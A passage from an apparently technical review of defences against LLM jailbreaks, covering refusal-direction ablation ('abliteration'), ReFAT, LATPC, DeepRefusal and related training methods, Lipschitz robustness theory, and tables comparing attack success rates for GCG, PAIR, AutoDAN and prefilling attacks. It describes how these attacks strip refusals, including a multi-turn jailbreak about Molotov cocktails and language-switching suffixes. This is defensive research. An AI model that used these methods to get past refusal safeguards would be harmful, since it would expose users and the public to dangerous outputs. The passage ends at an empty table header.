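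The same paper also tested strengthening the refusal component as a defence. On Gemma-2-9B, this kept the ASR of three jailbreak templates at 0 to 16%, but a fourth, in which the model plays an "evil confidant", still reached 54 to 69%. Prompt attacks seem to share an effect on the refusal direction, but undoing that effect does not stop all of them.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Yu and colleagues describe attacks as making a harmful request look benign to the model. Arditi and colleagues more cautiously note that their direction could stand for "harm", "danger" or nothing easily named. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction still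 marks the request as harmful. If so, a model trained without its refusal direction may still have a signal it can use to refuse.

### The ReFAT algorithm

ReFAT is ordinary fine-tuning with one change. Each batch contains harmful requests $x$ paired with refusals $y$, and harmless requests $x'$ paired with helpful answers $y'$. With probability $p$, the algorithm removes the refusal direction from the activations of the harmful requests before it computes the loss. The harmless requests always run unperturbed. On average, training minimises

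$$-\,p\,\log P_\theta(y\mid x,\ \hat r\text{ removed})\;-\;(1-p)\,\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\log P_\theta(y'\mid x').$$

Yu and colleagues tried four values of $p$ and chose 0.5. With $p=1$, the model would never be trained to refuse in its normal state, the one it runs in after release.

The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so the algorithm recomputes it at each layer every four steps by running 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, sampled from the training data, through the current model. It removes these directions in the last three quarters of the network, from layer 8 onwards in Llama 3 and Mistral. The training set consists of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, plus 150 harmless requests that sound risky, to discourage over-refusal. One pass through the data was enough, and further passes led to overfitting.

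During training, the algorithm leaves out the constant $c$, because computing it took extra time and brought little improvement. Training therefore sets the value along the refusal direction to zero, but Yu and colleagues' attack sets it to the harmless average. They also write the removal in the loss as a plain subtraction of the direction, although the text describes a projection. The table above shows that the two operations can give different results.

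ReFAT trains against some perturbations that the gradient-based methods miss, since it changes many layers at once with no limit on the size of the change. But the only change it makes is to remove the refusal direction and, as described, it does this on the request and not on the answer.

ReFAT mainly saves compute. It needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per training example, about a ninth of what CAT and LAT need. R2D2 needs about 1,000 times as many passes as ReFAT, counting forward and backward passes together. The figure of 1,700 that Yu and colleagues report is the ratio of forward passes alone.

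How well the defence works depends on the requests used to compute the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues found that some suffixes still broke the trained Llama model by getting it to switch to Italian or a colloquial English dialect. They had estimated the direction from standard English instructions and suspect that it did not cover these cases, so they recommend using a more varied set of requests.

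### How close ablation comes to the worst perturbation

ReFAT removes the refusal direction instead of searching for the worst perturbation, on the grounds that this is a good approximation. Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing the unit-length refusal direction with 99 random unit vectors. For each harmful request, they added each vector to the residual stream at all layers and ranked the 100 vectors by their effect on a safety score. The refusal directions computed from the last few layers ranked near the top.

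Outranking random vectors is a low bar in a space with so many dimensions. An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, and the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}=1/64$, or 0.016. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the safety score $z$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta z\approx\nabla z^\top\delta=\|\nabla z\|\,\|\delta\|\cos(\nabla z,\delta).$$

A step along the gradient, with its sign chosen to lower safety, has the largest effect for its length. A typical random vector has about a 64th of that effect, and the best of 99 has about a 25th. A direction whose cosine with the gradient is 0.1 would therefore beat all 99 almost every time, with only a tenth of the effect that a gradient search could get from its first step. So a direction can rank first in this test and still be far from the worst case.

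Ablation experiments show the same gap between the refusal direction and random ones. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that ablating the refusal direction in four models cut refusals from 92–99% to 2–6%, while ablating a random direction changed nothing. This is good evidence that the refusal direction matters, but almost anything that matters would differ from a random direction in this way.

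The test also differed from training in that it added a vector of length one, whereas ReFAT deletes the component along the refusal direction, whatever its size. A vector of length one is small in the late layers of Llama-3-8B, where values along that direction run from roughly −10 to 20. In the example above, adding the vector would change the value by 1, while ablation changes it by 7. The good ranks also came only from the last few layers, although ReFAT removes directions from layer 8 onwards.

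There is also a problem with the signs. The paper defines the safety score as

$$z=\frac{\log P(\text{refusal})}{\log P(\text{compliance})}.$$

Both logarithms are negative. If the refusal has a probability of 0.9 and the compliant answer 0.01, then $z$ is about 0.02. With the probabilities swapped, it is about 44. The score is lowest when the model is most likely to refuse, but the paper treats a low score as unsafe. The paper also says that it adds $\hat r$, which should encourage refusal. As written, the test therefore shows that adding the refusal direction is very effective at making the model refuse. Yu and colleagues presumably meant to take the difference of the logarithms and to subtract the direction. If so, the ratio and the addition must both be misprints, because correcting only one would put the refusal direction at the bottom of the ranking.

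Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, provide better evidence because they used gradients to search for a direction. Removing the direction should make a model answer harmful requests but barely affect its answers to harmless ones, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. Across models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the direction they found worked about as well as removing the difference in means, and subtracting it worked better on average.

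So the difference in means may be hard to improve on when the attacker has to remove one direction for all requests. But Wollschläger and colleagues penalised side effects rather than searching for the worst perturbation. They also generated the target answers by removing the difference in means, which may have biased the search towards that direction. An attacker using PGD can fit a separate perturbation to every request. Running such a search at the same perturbation size and comparing the damage would test Yu and colleagues' claim directly.

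Wollschläger and colleagues also found multi-dimensional cones of directions that all control refusal, and several directions that work independently of one another. A model trained with ReFAT therefore has other ways to refuse once one direction is removed, but an attacker also has other directions to remove. These directions probably vary less for refusals of harmful requests than for refusals in general. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to each other than to those for refusals of tasks the model couldn't do.

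### Removing only part of the direction

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* that ReFAT treats every entry of an activation as equally relevant to safety. Their method, LATPC, perturbs only selected entries during training and applies a correction at inference to reduce over-refusal.

At each step, LATPC pairs 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless ones and takes the difference between the activations in each pair. For every entry of the vector it computes the average difference $\bar D$ and the variance across pairs. A mask $M$ keeps the 30% of entries with the lowest variance, on the theory that stable differences are the ones that matter for refusal. The perturbed activation is

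$$h'=h-\lambda\,M\odot\bar D,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\lambda=0.6$. The model then trains to refuse from this state, with a second loss on general data.

This is a milder change than ablation. If the average difference were spread evenly over all entries, the perturbation would be $0.6\times\sqrt{0.3}\approx0.33$ times as long as $\bar D$. It is probably shorter, because entries with small values also tend to vary little. The rule would rank an entry whose difference is always about 0.01 above one whose difference ranges from 1 to 3, although the second separates harmful from harmless requests far more. A later part of the paper says the method chooses the entries with the highest variability, which contradicts the formula. When Yi and colleagues used their perturbation as an attack, its highest ASR on HarmBench across four places in the layer was 38.6%.

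The training makes models refuse too much. Without the correction, LATPC versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma refused between 48.5 and 83.1% of a set of harmless requests that merely look harmful. Yi and colleagues therefore train a linear classifier at each layer to tell such requests from plainly harmless ones. If the classifier's probability $\sigma(w^\top h+b)$ exceeds a threshold $P_0$ close to zero, the software moves the activation just far enough to bring it down to the threshold:

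$$\tilde h=h+\delta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|},\qquad \delta=\frac{\sigma^{-1}(P_0)-w^\top h-b}{\|w\|}.$$

For example, if $w$ has length 2, the score $w^\top h+b$ is 3 (a probability of 95%) and the threshold is 1% (a score of −4.6), the activation moves by $(-4.6-3)/2=-3.8$ along $w$.

The correction reduced over-refusal to between 33.1% and 45.0%. The rate for Llama 3 was 36.2%, although it is 26.2% in the paper's main results.

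The formula does not limit the correction to harmless requests. The classifier has no class for harmful ones, and a harmful request may well exceed the threshold and be pushed towards the harmless side. That could explain why the correction raised the ASR of one strong prompt attack on Mistral from 10.7% to 26.4%. On Llama 3, however, it lowered the ASR from 67.9% to 13.8%, which the mechanism does not explain. Much of LATPC's protection for Llama 3 against this attack therefore comes from the correction rather than the adversarial training, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the correction.

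### Later methods

DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. It selects each layer with probability $p$, then selects each token within those layers with the same probability. At the chosen $p=0.5$, this affects about a quarter of all layer-token combinations, including tokens in the answer, so the model has to refuse from many partly damaged states. Raising $p$ increased refusals of harmless test requests from 20% at $p=0$ to 28.5% at 0.5 and 49.5% at 1.

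Xie and colleagues compute one direction before training and keep it fixed. Directions recomputed during training were unstable and often failed to control refusal. In their tests, variants with recomputed or layer-specific directions, both features of ReFAT, withstood ablation far less well. DeepRefusal also trains on refusals that follow 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Without these examples, attacks that started the model's answer with harmful text succeeded 83.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% with them, so training with the refusal direction removed does not by itself teach a model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer.

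*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which reintroduces a small search for the worst case. "Abliteration" is a common name for Arditi and colleagues' weight edit. At each training step, ART computes the refusal direction at every layer and tries the edit on one layer at a time. It keeps the edit that makes the harmful answers most likely, then updates the original weights to make those answers less likely under that edit. This search has one candidate per layer, whereas LAT searches a whole ball of perturbations. ART made abliteration less successful but did not stop it.

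Other developers try to keep the attacker from finding a useful direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights to replace the activations that cause refusal with random substitutes, and adjusts later parts of the model to use the substitutes. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) proposes a defence that needs no fine-tuning and plants a false signal for the attacker to remove. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train the model so that its activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference in means, while it still refuses the harmful ones.

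Brugere and colleagues argue that ReFAT, ART and DeepRefusal all leave the two groups of activations separable. An attacker can then estimate a new direction from other prompts, another layer or another token position, whereas training covered only the removal of directions the developer had estimated. ReFAT partly addresses this objection by recomputing its directions as the model changes, but it always uses the same pool of requests and the same token position.

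## What theory says about larger perturbations and other layers

A model's refusals are more likely to survive perturbations outside those used in training if its behaviour changes slowly as a perturbation grows or moves to another layer.

### How far a margin reaches

Let $s$ be a score that is positive when a refusal is likelier than a harmful answer, such as the difference between their log-probabilities. The margin $m$ is the score on the unperturbed request. Suppose that some constant $L$ limits how fast the score can change:

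$$|s(x+\delta)-s(x)|\le L\,\|\delta\|\quad\text{for every }\delta.$$

A perturbation of length $r$ can then lower the score by at most $Lr$, so the refusal stays more likely as long as $r<m/L$. With $m=3$ and $L=10$, $m/L$ is 0.3.

$L$ is a Lipschitz constant. For classifiers with several classes, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores as $L$ and gives a guaranteed radius of $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. No larger radius can be guaranteed from $m$ and $L$ alone, because some function with the same two values fails at exactly that distance (*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, 2022).

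A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness, because the guarantee also depends on $L$. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that a model can have a large margin and still fail under a tiny perturbation if the score varies rapidly near the point where it changes sign.

CAT's cut-offs are log-probabilities of $-0.5$ for the refusal and $-5$ for the harmful answer, so a model that just meets both has a margin of 4.5 with the training perturbation in place. If this were the smallest margin in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the refusal would remain more likely than that harmful answer up to a radius of $\varepsilon+4.5/L$. The extra distance is 0.45 if $L$ is 10 and 0.0045 if $L$ is 1,000. Fu and Wang relaxed the cut-offs to preserve more of the models' general ability, which reduces the margin to 2.

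### Training does not supply the bound

Adversarial training does not measure $L$ or limit it outside the ball. For example, two models trained with $\varepsilon=0.05$ would have the same training loss if one had a score of 1 under every perturbation and the other had a score of 1 up to a distance of 0.05, then dropped steeply enough to be negative at 0.052. A real network may well stay robust somewhat beyond the ball, but the loss does not require it, and Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier failed soon after perturbations exceeded its training radius.

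Brau and colleagues explain that PGD may miss the worst perturbation even inside the ball, so training minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

A developer could instead try to calculate $L$ from the weights. If every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, the product of these constants is a valid bound for the whole network. But *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no finite constant in any $\ell_p$ norm. Attention multiplies its inputs with one another, so its sensitivity can increase without limit as the inputs grow. A finite constant can still hold within a limited region, but it is hard to find. Even for plain feed-forward networks, calculating the constant is NP-hard, and theoretical bounds tend to be far above the actual value (*How Smooth Is Attention?*, 2023).

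*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) changed the architecture and constrained the weights to give the model a Lipschitz bound. A 145-million-parameter language model with a bound of 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required raising the bound to $10^{264}$, which makes the guaranteed radius too small to be useful.

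The true sensitivity of that model is probably much lower. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation entry was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model, so the model was operating far from the worst case. The lack of a useful guarantee is therefore only weak evidence that a model is fragile. Still, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guaranteed radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

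Some evidence suggests that a smaller bound makes failure more gradual. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. As the perturbations grew, the classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy, while the other's confidence in the right answer fell sharply.

### Perturbations without a limit

If the attacker has no budget at all, some perturbation always works. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove this for transformers that normalise the input to each attention and MLP step, as most current ones do. Such a step has the form

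$$g(x)=x+f(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

where LN (layer normalisation) rescales a vector so that its length stays within a fixed limit. The length of $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ therefore never exceeds some number $M$, however large $x$ is.

To produce a chosen output $y$, the attacker needs an $x$ that satisfies $x=y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side always has norm at most $M+\|y\|$, so it maps the ball of that radius into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that a continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point, which here is the required $x$. Repeating the argument from the last step back to the first gives input embeddings that produce any chosen final vectors.

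The proof holds for any continuous $f$, so training the weights differently cannot prevent this. It also holds if the attacker leaves the request intact and adds one vector of their choice after it, because earlier positions never depend on later ones. The attacker can then choose the first token of the answer, provided some final vector makes that token the most likely. Jiang and Haghtalab also demonstrated the result on GPT-2 by finding embeddings whose final vectors decode to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 news article.

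The theorem does not cover prompts made of real tokens, and it gives no efficient way to find the embeddings, which may have to be far larger than normal ones. Jiang and Haghtalab note that some outputs may be reachable only from very large or unusual inputs, so adversarial training could still make an attack harder by increasing how far it must move the embeddings. The theory does not predict whether a model fails at twice the perturbation budget used in training or at a hundred times that budget.

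### The same budget at another layer

A small example shows why robustness at the input need not carry over to inner layers. Suppose an early layer turns the input $x$ into $h=Ax$ and the later layers compute the score $s=c\cdot h$, with

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=(0.1,\;1),\qquad m=0.5.$$

As a function of the input, the score is $0.2x_1+0.1x_2$. Its Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.1^2}\approx0.224$, so the model withstands every input perturbation up to a length of $0.5/0.224\approx2.24$. For perturbations of $h$, the constant is the length of $c$, about 1.005, so the model is guaranteed to withstand them only up to a length of about 0.50.

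The most damaging change to $h$ is roughly $(-0.05,-0.50)$, almost entirely in the second entry. The early layer shrinks that entry to a tenth, so an attacker who perturbs the input would need a perturbation of length 4.95 to cause the same change. The smallest input perturbation with the same effect on the score is $(-2,-1)$, which works mainly through the first entry. It changes $h$ by $(-4,-0.1)$, which is eight times as long as the direct attack on $h$.

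Training against input perturbations can lead to this model or to one that is much more robust inside. Suppose that before training $A$ had the diagonal entries 2 and 1, with the same $c$. Both radii would then be about 0.5. Training could reduce the influence of the second entry in the early layer or in the later ones:

| | Early layer changes | Later layers change |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal of $A$ | 2, 0.1 | 2, 1 |
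| $c$ | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Score in terms of the input | $0.2x_1+0.1x_2$ | $0.2x_1+0.1x_2$ |
| Radius at the input | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Radius at $h$ | 0.50 | 3.54 |

The two models give the same score for every input, so no test with embeddings or prompts can distinguish them, but their robustness at the inner layer differs by a factor of seven. In a residual stream, the early layer would subtract 90% of the second entry. A vector that an attacker adds after this step would not be reduced.

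A guarantee does carry over from the latent layer to the input. If the first model withstands every change to $h$ up to 0.50, it must withstand every input perturbation up to 0.25, because $A$ at most doubles a vector's length. This partly supports using latent attacks as a stress test for prompts. But the guaranteed input radius is only a ninth of the true one, so a model that fails a latent test may still be quite robust at the input.

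The example also shows why raw perturbation sizes can't be compared across layers. If the early layer multiplied $h$ by 10 and the later layers divided by 10, the model would behave exactly as before, but the radius at $h$ would be 4.98 instead of 0.50, which is larger than the radius at the input.

Dividing by the typical length of the activations corrects for units but not for direction. If inputs are usually around $(10,10)$, then $h$ is around $(20,1)$ in the original units. A change of 0.5 to the second entry is 2.5% of the length of $h$, but half that entry's usual value.

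### An explanation of continuous adversarial training

In a 2026 ICLR paper, Fu and Wang ask why training on perturbed embeddings should help against text attacks, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

Their setting is in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains $N$ examples, each a vector $x_i$ with a number $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, followed by a query $x_q$. The vector $w$ is different for each prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples to predict $w\cdot x_q$. A matrix $W$ turns each $x_i$ into an embedding, and a single linear attention layer computes the prediction.

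In training, an adversary perturbs the embedding of each example by up to $\varepsilon$ to increase the squared error. In the test, the adversary changes each of the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ before the model embeds it. These changes represent an adversarial suffix. The attack comes from *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), which used a similar model to argue that resisting a suffix four times as long requires training on suffixes only twice as long.

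The exact training problem is too hard to solve, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on its loss. Their solution is easiest to understand when $x$ is a single number with variance 1, $W$ is a single number $v$ and the prompt contains many examples. The trained model then predicts

$$\hat y=\frac{v^2}{v^2+\varepsilon^2}\,\hat w\,x_q,$$

where $\hat w$ is the estimate of $w$ from the examples. With $v=1$, the fraction is 1 for $\varepsilon=0$ and 0.5 for $\varepsilon=1$.

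Suppose $w$ and $x_q$ are both 1 and the attacker can move $\hat w$ by 2 in either direction. Without adversarial training, the worst error is 2. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon=1$ makes the model respond less to its examples, so its worst prediction is $-0.5$ and its worst error falls to 1.5. But the trained model also predicts 0.5 instead of the correct 1 when there is no attack.

For the general case, Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under attack is at most

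$$\mathcal O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal O(1).$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which $W$ stretches different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The bound grows as the attack gets stronger and shrinks as the training radius increases. Fu and Wang argue that this explains CAT's success.

That conclusion does not follow from the theorem, because lowering an upper bound on the error does not necessarily lower the error. In the single-number example without an attack, the error rises with $\varepsilon$ while the bound falls. In the proof, the $\mathcal O(1)$ term is the variance of the correct answers, which is twice the error of a model that always predicts zero, so the theorem does not show that the trained model does better than one that ignores its prompt.

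Nor does the radius always matter much. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the training radius adds only 0.000006 to the denominator.

The derivation also has a gap. Fu and Wang treat one term of the loss as constant, but it contains $W$, which also changes during training. Their solution therefore gives the best attention weights for a fixed $W$, not the best combination of the two. In the single-number case, the remaining loss is proportional to $\varepsilon^2/(v^2+\varepsilon^2)$, so training can reduce it further by increasing $v$. Perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ then become negligible compared with the embeddings, the fraction in the prediction returns towards 1 and the protection disappears.

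### The regulariser and its measured effect

The bound is lower when the singular values are similar. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and two singular values of 1, the sum of fourth powers divided by the denominator is about 1.9. If the values are 1.8 and 0.2, with the same average, it is about 164. Fu and Wang therefore add the penalty

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

to CAT's loss, where $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value. They call the result ER-CAT (embedding-regularised CAT). It added between 87 and 203 seconds to the training time.

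They tested it on six models with six attacks. The table shows the ASR of the suffix attack GCG and the rewriting attack PAIR. The win rate, a measure of general usefulness, is the share of a model's answers that a judge model rates above those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for length.

| Model | GCG ASR, CAT → ER-CAT | PAIR ASR, CAT → ER-CAT | Win rate, original / CAT / ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
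| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 → 16.4% | 7.8 → 16.0% | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 → 7.6% | 12.2 → 16.2% | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 → 15.6% | 13.4 → 4.6% | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 → 2.4% | 5.0 → 3.8% | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 16.8% | 15.2 → 13.6% | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0 → 16.0% | 4.4 → 3.6% | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4% |

ER-CAT made Llama 2 more robust with almost no loss of usefulness. On Vicuna and Mistral, it preserved much more usefulness but lost some robustness, especially against PAIR on Vicuna. Llama 3.1 became much less useful, and its ASR under BEAST, another suffix attack, rose from 4.4% to 9.0%.

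It is unclear how much of this comes from the regulariser. Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT, which could by itself preserve usefulness but reduce robustness. They report no run with the lower weight and no regulariser, which would separate the two effects. Varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1 produced no consistent trend. They suspect that the optimiser's rescaling of gradients cancels much of the change. The penalty did bring the singular values closer together, though perhaps not by enough.

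Fu and Wang also varied the training radius from 0 to 0.1. On Vicuna, CAT's win rate fell rapidly as the radius grew. The single-number example has a similar drawback, but the bound does not reflect it.

### From the linear model to a real one

Real language models break most of the theorem's assumptions. They have many layers, with nonlinear attention, MLPs and normalisation. The theorem also assumes that training starts from a special initialisation with many weights at zero, whereas CAT starts from a trained chat model. The theorem's adversary only tries to make a numerical prediction wrong, not to elicit a particular harmful answer.

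The inputs differ too. Fu and Wang's vectors $x_i$ come from a normal distribution and can change by any small amount, although the paper compares them to one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position of the chosen token and zeros elsewhere. Replacing one token with another always moves a one-hot vector by $\sqrt2$, so a suffix attack corresponds to a few large jumps.

The theorem covers perturbations larger than those in training, because $\rho$ can take any value. It also extends to embedding attacks if $\sigma_{\min}$ is above zero, because every embedding change of length $r$ then results from some input change of length at most $r/\sigma_{\min}$. The bound then grows only with the square of the attack's size.

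But this growth is gradual because the model is linear. Its prediction changes in proportion to the perturbation of its examples, so its behaviour inside a small ball determines its behaviour everywhere. A real network's predictions can stay nearly constant inside the training ball and change sharply outside it.

The bound does not cover attacks on inner layers. Training and testing both perturb the model's input, and a model with one attention layer has no later layer where an attacker could add a vector. We therefore cannot tell from the analysis whether CAT makes a deep model's later layers less sensitive or only trains its early layers to cancel the perturbation.

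## Tests with adversarial prompts

Most tests of these defences use adversarial prompts, which can move the embeddings much further than the perturbations used in training. These tests therefore give a first indication of whether robustness extends to larger perturbations.

### How far text moves an embedding

Suppose two tokens have embeddings $a$ and $b$ of the same length $R$, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. Replacing one token with the other moves the embedding by

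$$\|a-b\|=R\sqrt{2(1-c)}.$$

If the embeddings are orthogonal, $c$ is 0 and the distance is about $1.41R$. CAT's usual budgets are 0.05 to 0.1 times the average embedding length, so a swap would move the embedding 14 to 28 times as far as a training perturbation could.

The conclusion holds even though real embeddings differ in length and need not be orthogonal. Two embeddings of average length with a cosine of 0.5 are $R$ apart, still ten times a budget of $0.1R$. Their cosine would have to exceed 0.995 for them to lie within that budget of each other. Near-duplicates, such as a word with and without a capital letter, could conceivably be within the budget, as could two unusually short embeddings, but an attacker who can pick any token has no reason to use only such pairs.

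GCG also adds tokens after the request, where CAT's search never placed a perturbation. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the whole request until the target model complies, so hardly any of the original tokens may remain.

But adversarial prompts are a weak way to search this larger region. If they rarely succeed, the model may be robust far from the training ball, or the search may have missed the places where it isn't. A high success rate is easier to interpret because it shows that the model isn't robust to those prompts.

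### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked their models with the first 40 requests of the HarmBench test set, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points of the attack success rate (ASR). They used the HarmBench classifier as the judge. The table gives the ASR for the original model and its CAT and CAPO versions. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve a jailbreak text.

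| Model | GCG: original / CAT / CAPO | AutoDAN: original / CAT / CAPO | PAIR: original / CAT / CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70 / 5 / 17.5% | 12.5 / 5 / 5% | 27.5 / 15 / 12.5% |
| Phi-3 | 25 / 5 / 0% | 12.5 / 2.5 / 0% | 40 / 40 / 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 / 17.5 / 20% | 65 / 0 / 0% | 90 / 77.5 / 7.5% |

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. For example, a bar chart shows 0% for CAPO on Gemma under both AutoDAN and PAIR, and R2D2's ASR under PAIR is 40% in the text but 60% in a table.

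CAT clearly helped against adversarial suffixes, even though their tokens lie far outside the training ball. The perturbations caused this improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 without perturbations, using a preference loss like CAPO's, GCG's ASR changed by only one request in 40. CAT and CAPO also stopped an adaptive attack that had succeeded on every request against the original Phi-3.

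Against PAIR, which rewrites the request, CAT protected Mistral on only five of the 40 requests and made no difference to Phi-3. This is probably because CAT trained the models to refuse requests whose token embeddings had shifted only slightly. A suffix leaves the original request in place, but a request rewritten by PAIR may not resemble any training example.

CAPO did much better against PAIR with the same kind of search. Its tendency to refuse harmless requests could explain part of the improvement on Mistral, but much less of the improvement on Phi-3, which still answered most harmless requests.

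Even simple rewording can get harmful answers from adversarially trained models. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried polite versions of the harmful requests, which are normally phrased as commands. Mistral trained with CAT complied with 15% of these, compared with 42.5% for the original model. For Gemma, CAPO raised compliance from 5% to 10%. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier marked several harmful answers as safe.

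The paper also reports a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, as further evidence that robustness carries over from embeddings to text. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that only four models were compared. All were CAPO versions of Gemma, and the comparison did not include PAIR.

Other groups have trained Mistral-7B with CAT and obtained very different results with PAIR. Yu and colleagues measured an ASR of 45.7%, and Dékány and colleagues measured 80% in *MIXAT* (2025). Fu and Wang measured 12.2%, but their model had also lost most of its usefulness. Yu and colleagues used a later release of Mistral and a different training set. The robustness of CAT on Mistral evidently varies from one trained model to another.

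### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues compared RT-EAT-LAT, their combination of refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations, with refusal training alone. Their judge was StrongReject, which uses GPT-4o to decide whether an attack succeeded. For the trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rates are averages over three training runs:

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | RT-EAT-LAT |
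|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| AutoPrompt (another token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Many worked examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG. The perturbations matter more against PAIR, where refusal training alone reduced robustness. The paper gives no result for Llama 3 with embedding perturbations alone, so how much the latent perturbations contributed is unclear.

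Sheshadri and colleagues also found jailbreaks by hand. One began as a student's question about the history of Molotov cocktails and ended by asking how to make them.

The choice of judge changes both the ASR and the apparent benefit of training. Switching from StrongReject to the HarmBench classifier raises the ASR on the original Llama 3 from 8.9% to 54.0% for PAIR and from 19.7% to 59.6% for GCG. On Llama 2, embedding-space training reduced PAIR's ASR from 17.7% to 3.0% according to StrongReject, a relative drop of 83%, but from 39.0% to 17.7% according to the HarmBench classifier, a relative drop of 55%. Neither judge is fully reliable. After checking by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the attacks StrongReject counted as successful had failed.

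This helps with an apparent conflict between papers. Yu and colleagues and Dékány and colleagues both tested the LAT version of Llama-3-8B that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, and found it weaker against PAIR than the original paper suggests:

| | Sheshadri and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Dékány and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | StrongReject with GPT-4o | Average of three judges | HarmBench classifier |
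| PAIR, original → LAT | 8.9 → 3.3% | 29.9 → 20.7% | 67.5 → 20.0% |
| GCG, original → LAT | 19.7 → 0.9% | 27.1 → 9.06% | 47.5 → 0% |

Differences between the judges alone could explain much of the gap. Yu and colleagues averaged the grades from the HarmBench classifier, a smaller version of StrongReject, and Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2. Averaging the two grades that Sheshadri and colleagues report for PAIR on the original model gives 31.5%, close to Yu and colleagues' 29.9%. The effect can be just as large for trained models. For Llama 2 with embedding-space training, switching from StrongReject to the HarmBench classifier raised PAIR's ASR from 3.0% to 17.7% and GCG's from 1.9% to 8.0%.

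The requests probably don't explain the higher rates. Half of Yu and colleagues' 400 requests came from AdvBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues had used to seed their training requests, so those should have been relatively similar to the LAT model's training data. Attack settings may matter more. PAIR's results depend on which model rewrites the prompts and how many attempts it gets. Both later groups used the open model Mixtral, though Yu and colleagues saw no significant change compared with earlier studies that used GPT-4. The measurements also differ, since 3.3% is an average over three training runs and the later figures are for one released model.

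In all three evaluations, LAT reduced the success of both PAIR and GCG, and it reduced GCG's by a larger proportion. The reduction under PAIR is uncertain, ranging from 31% to 70%. The training also seems hard to reproduce. When Dékány and colleagues trained Llama 3 with the public LAT code, PAIR still reached a success rate of 37.5% and GCG 17.5%.

### Refusal feature adversarial training

Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with CAT on the same training data, 400 test requests and three judges:

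| Model | GCG: original / CAT / ReFAT | PAIR: original / CAT / ReFAT |
|---|---|---|
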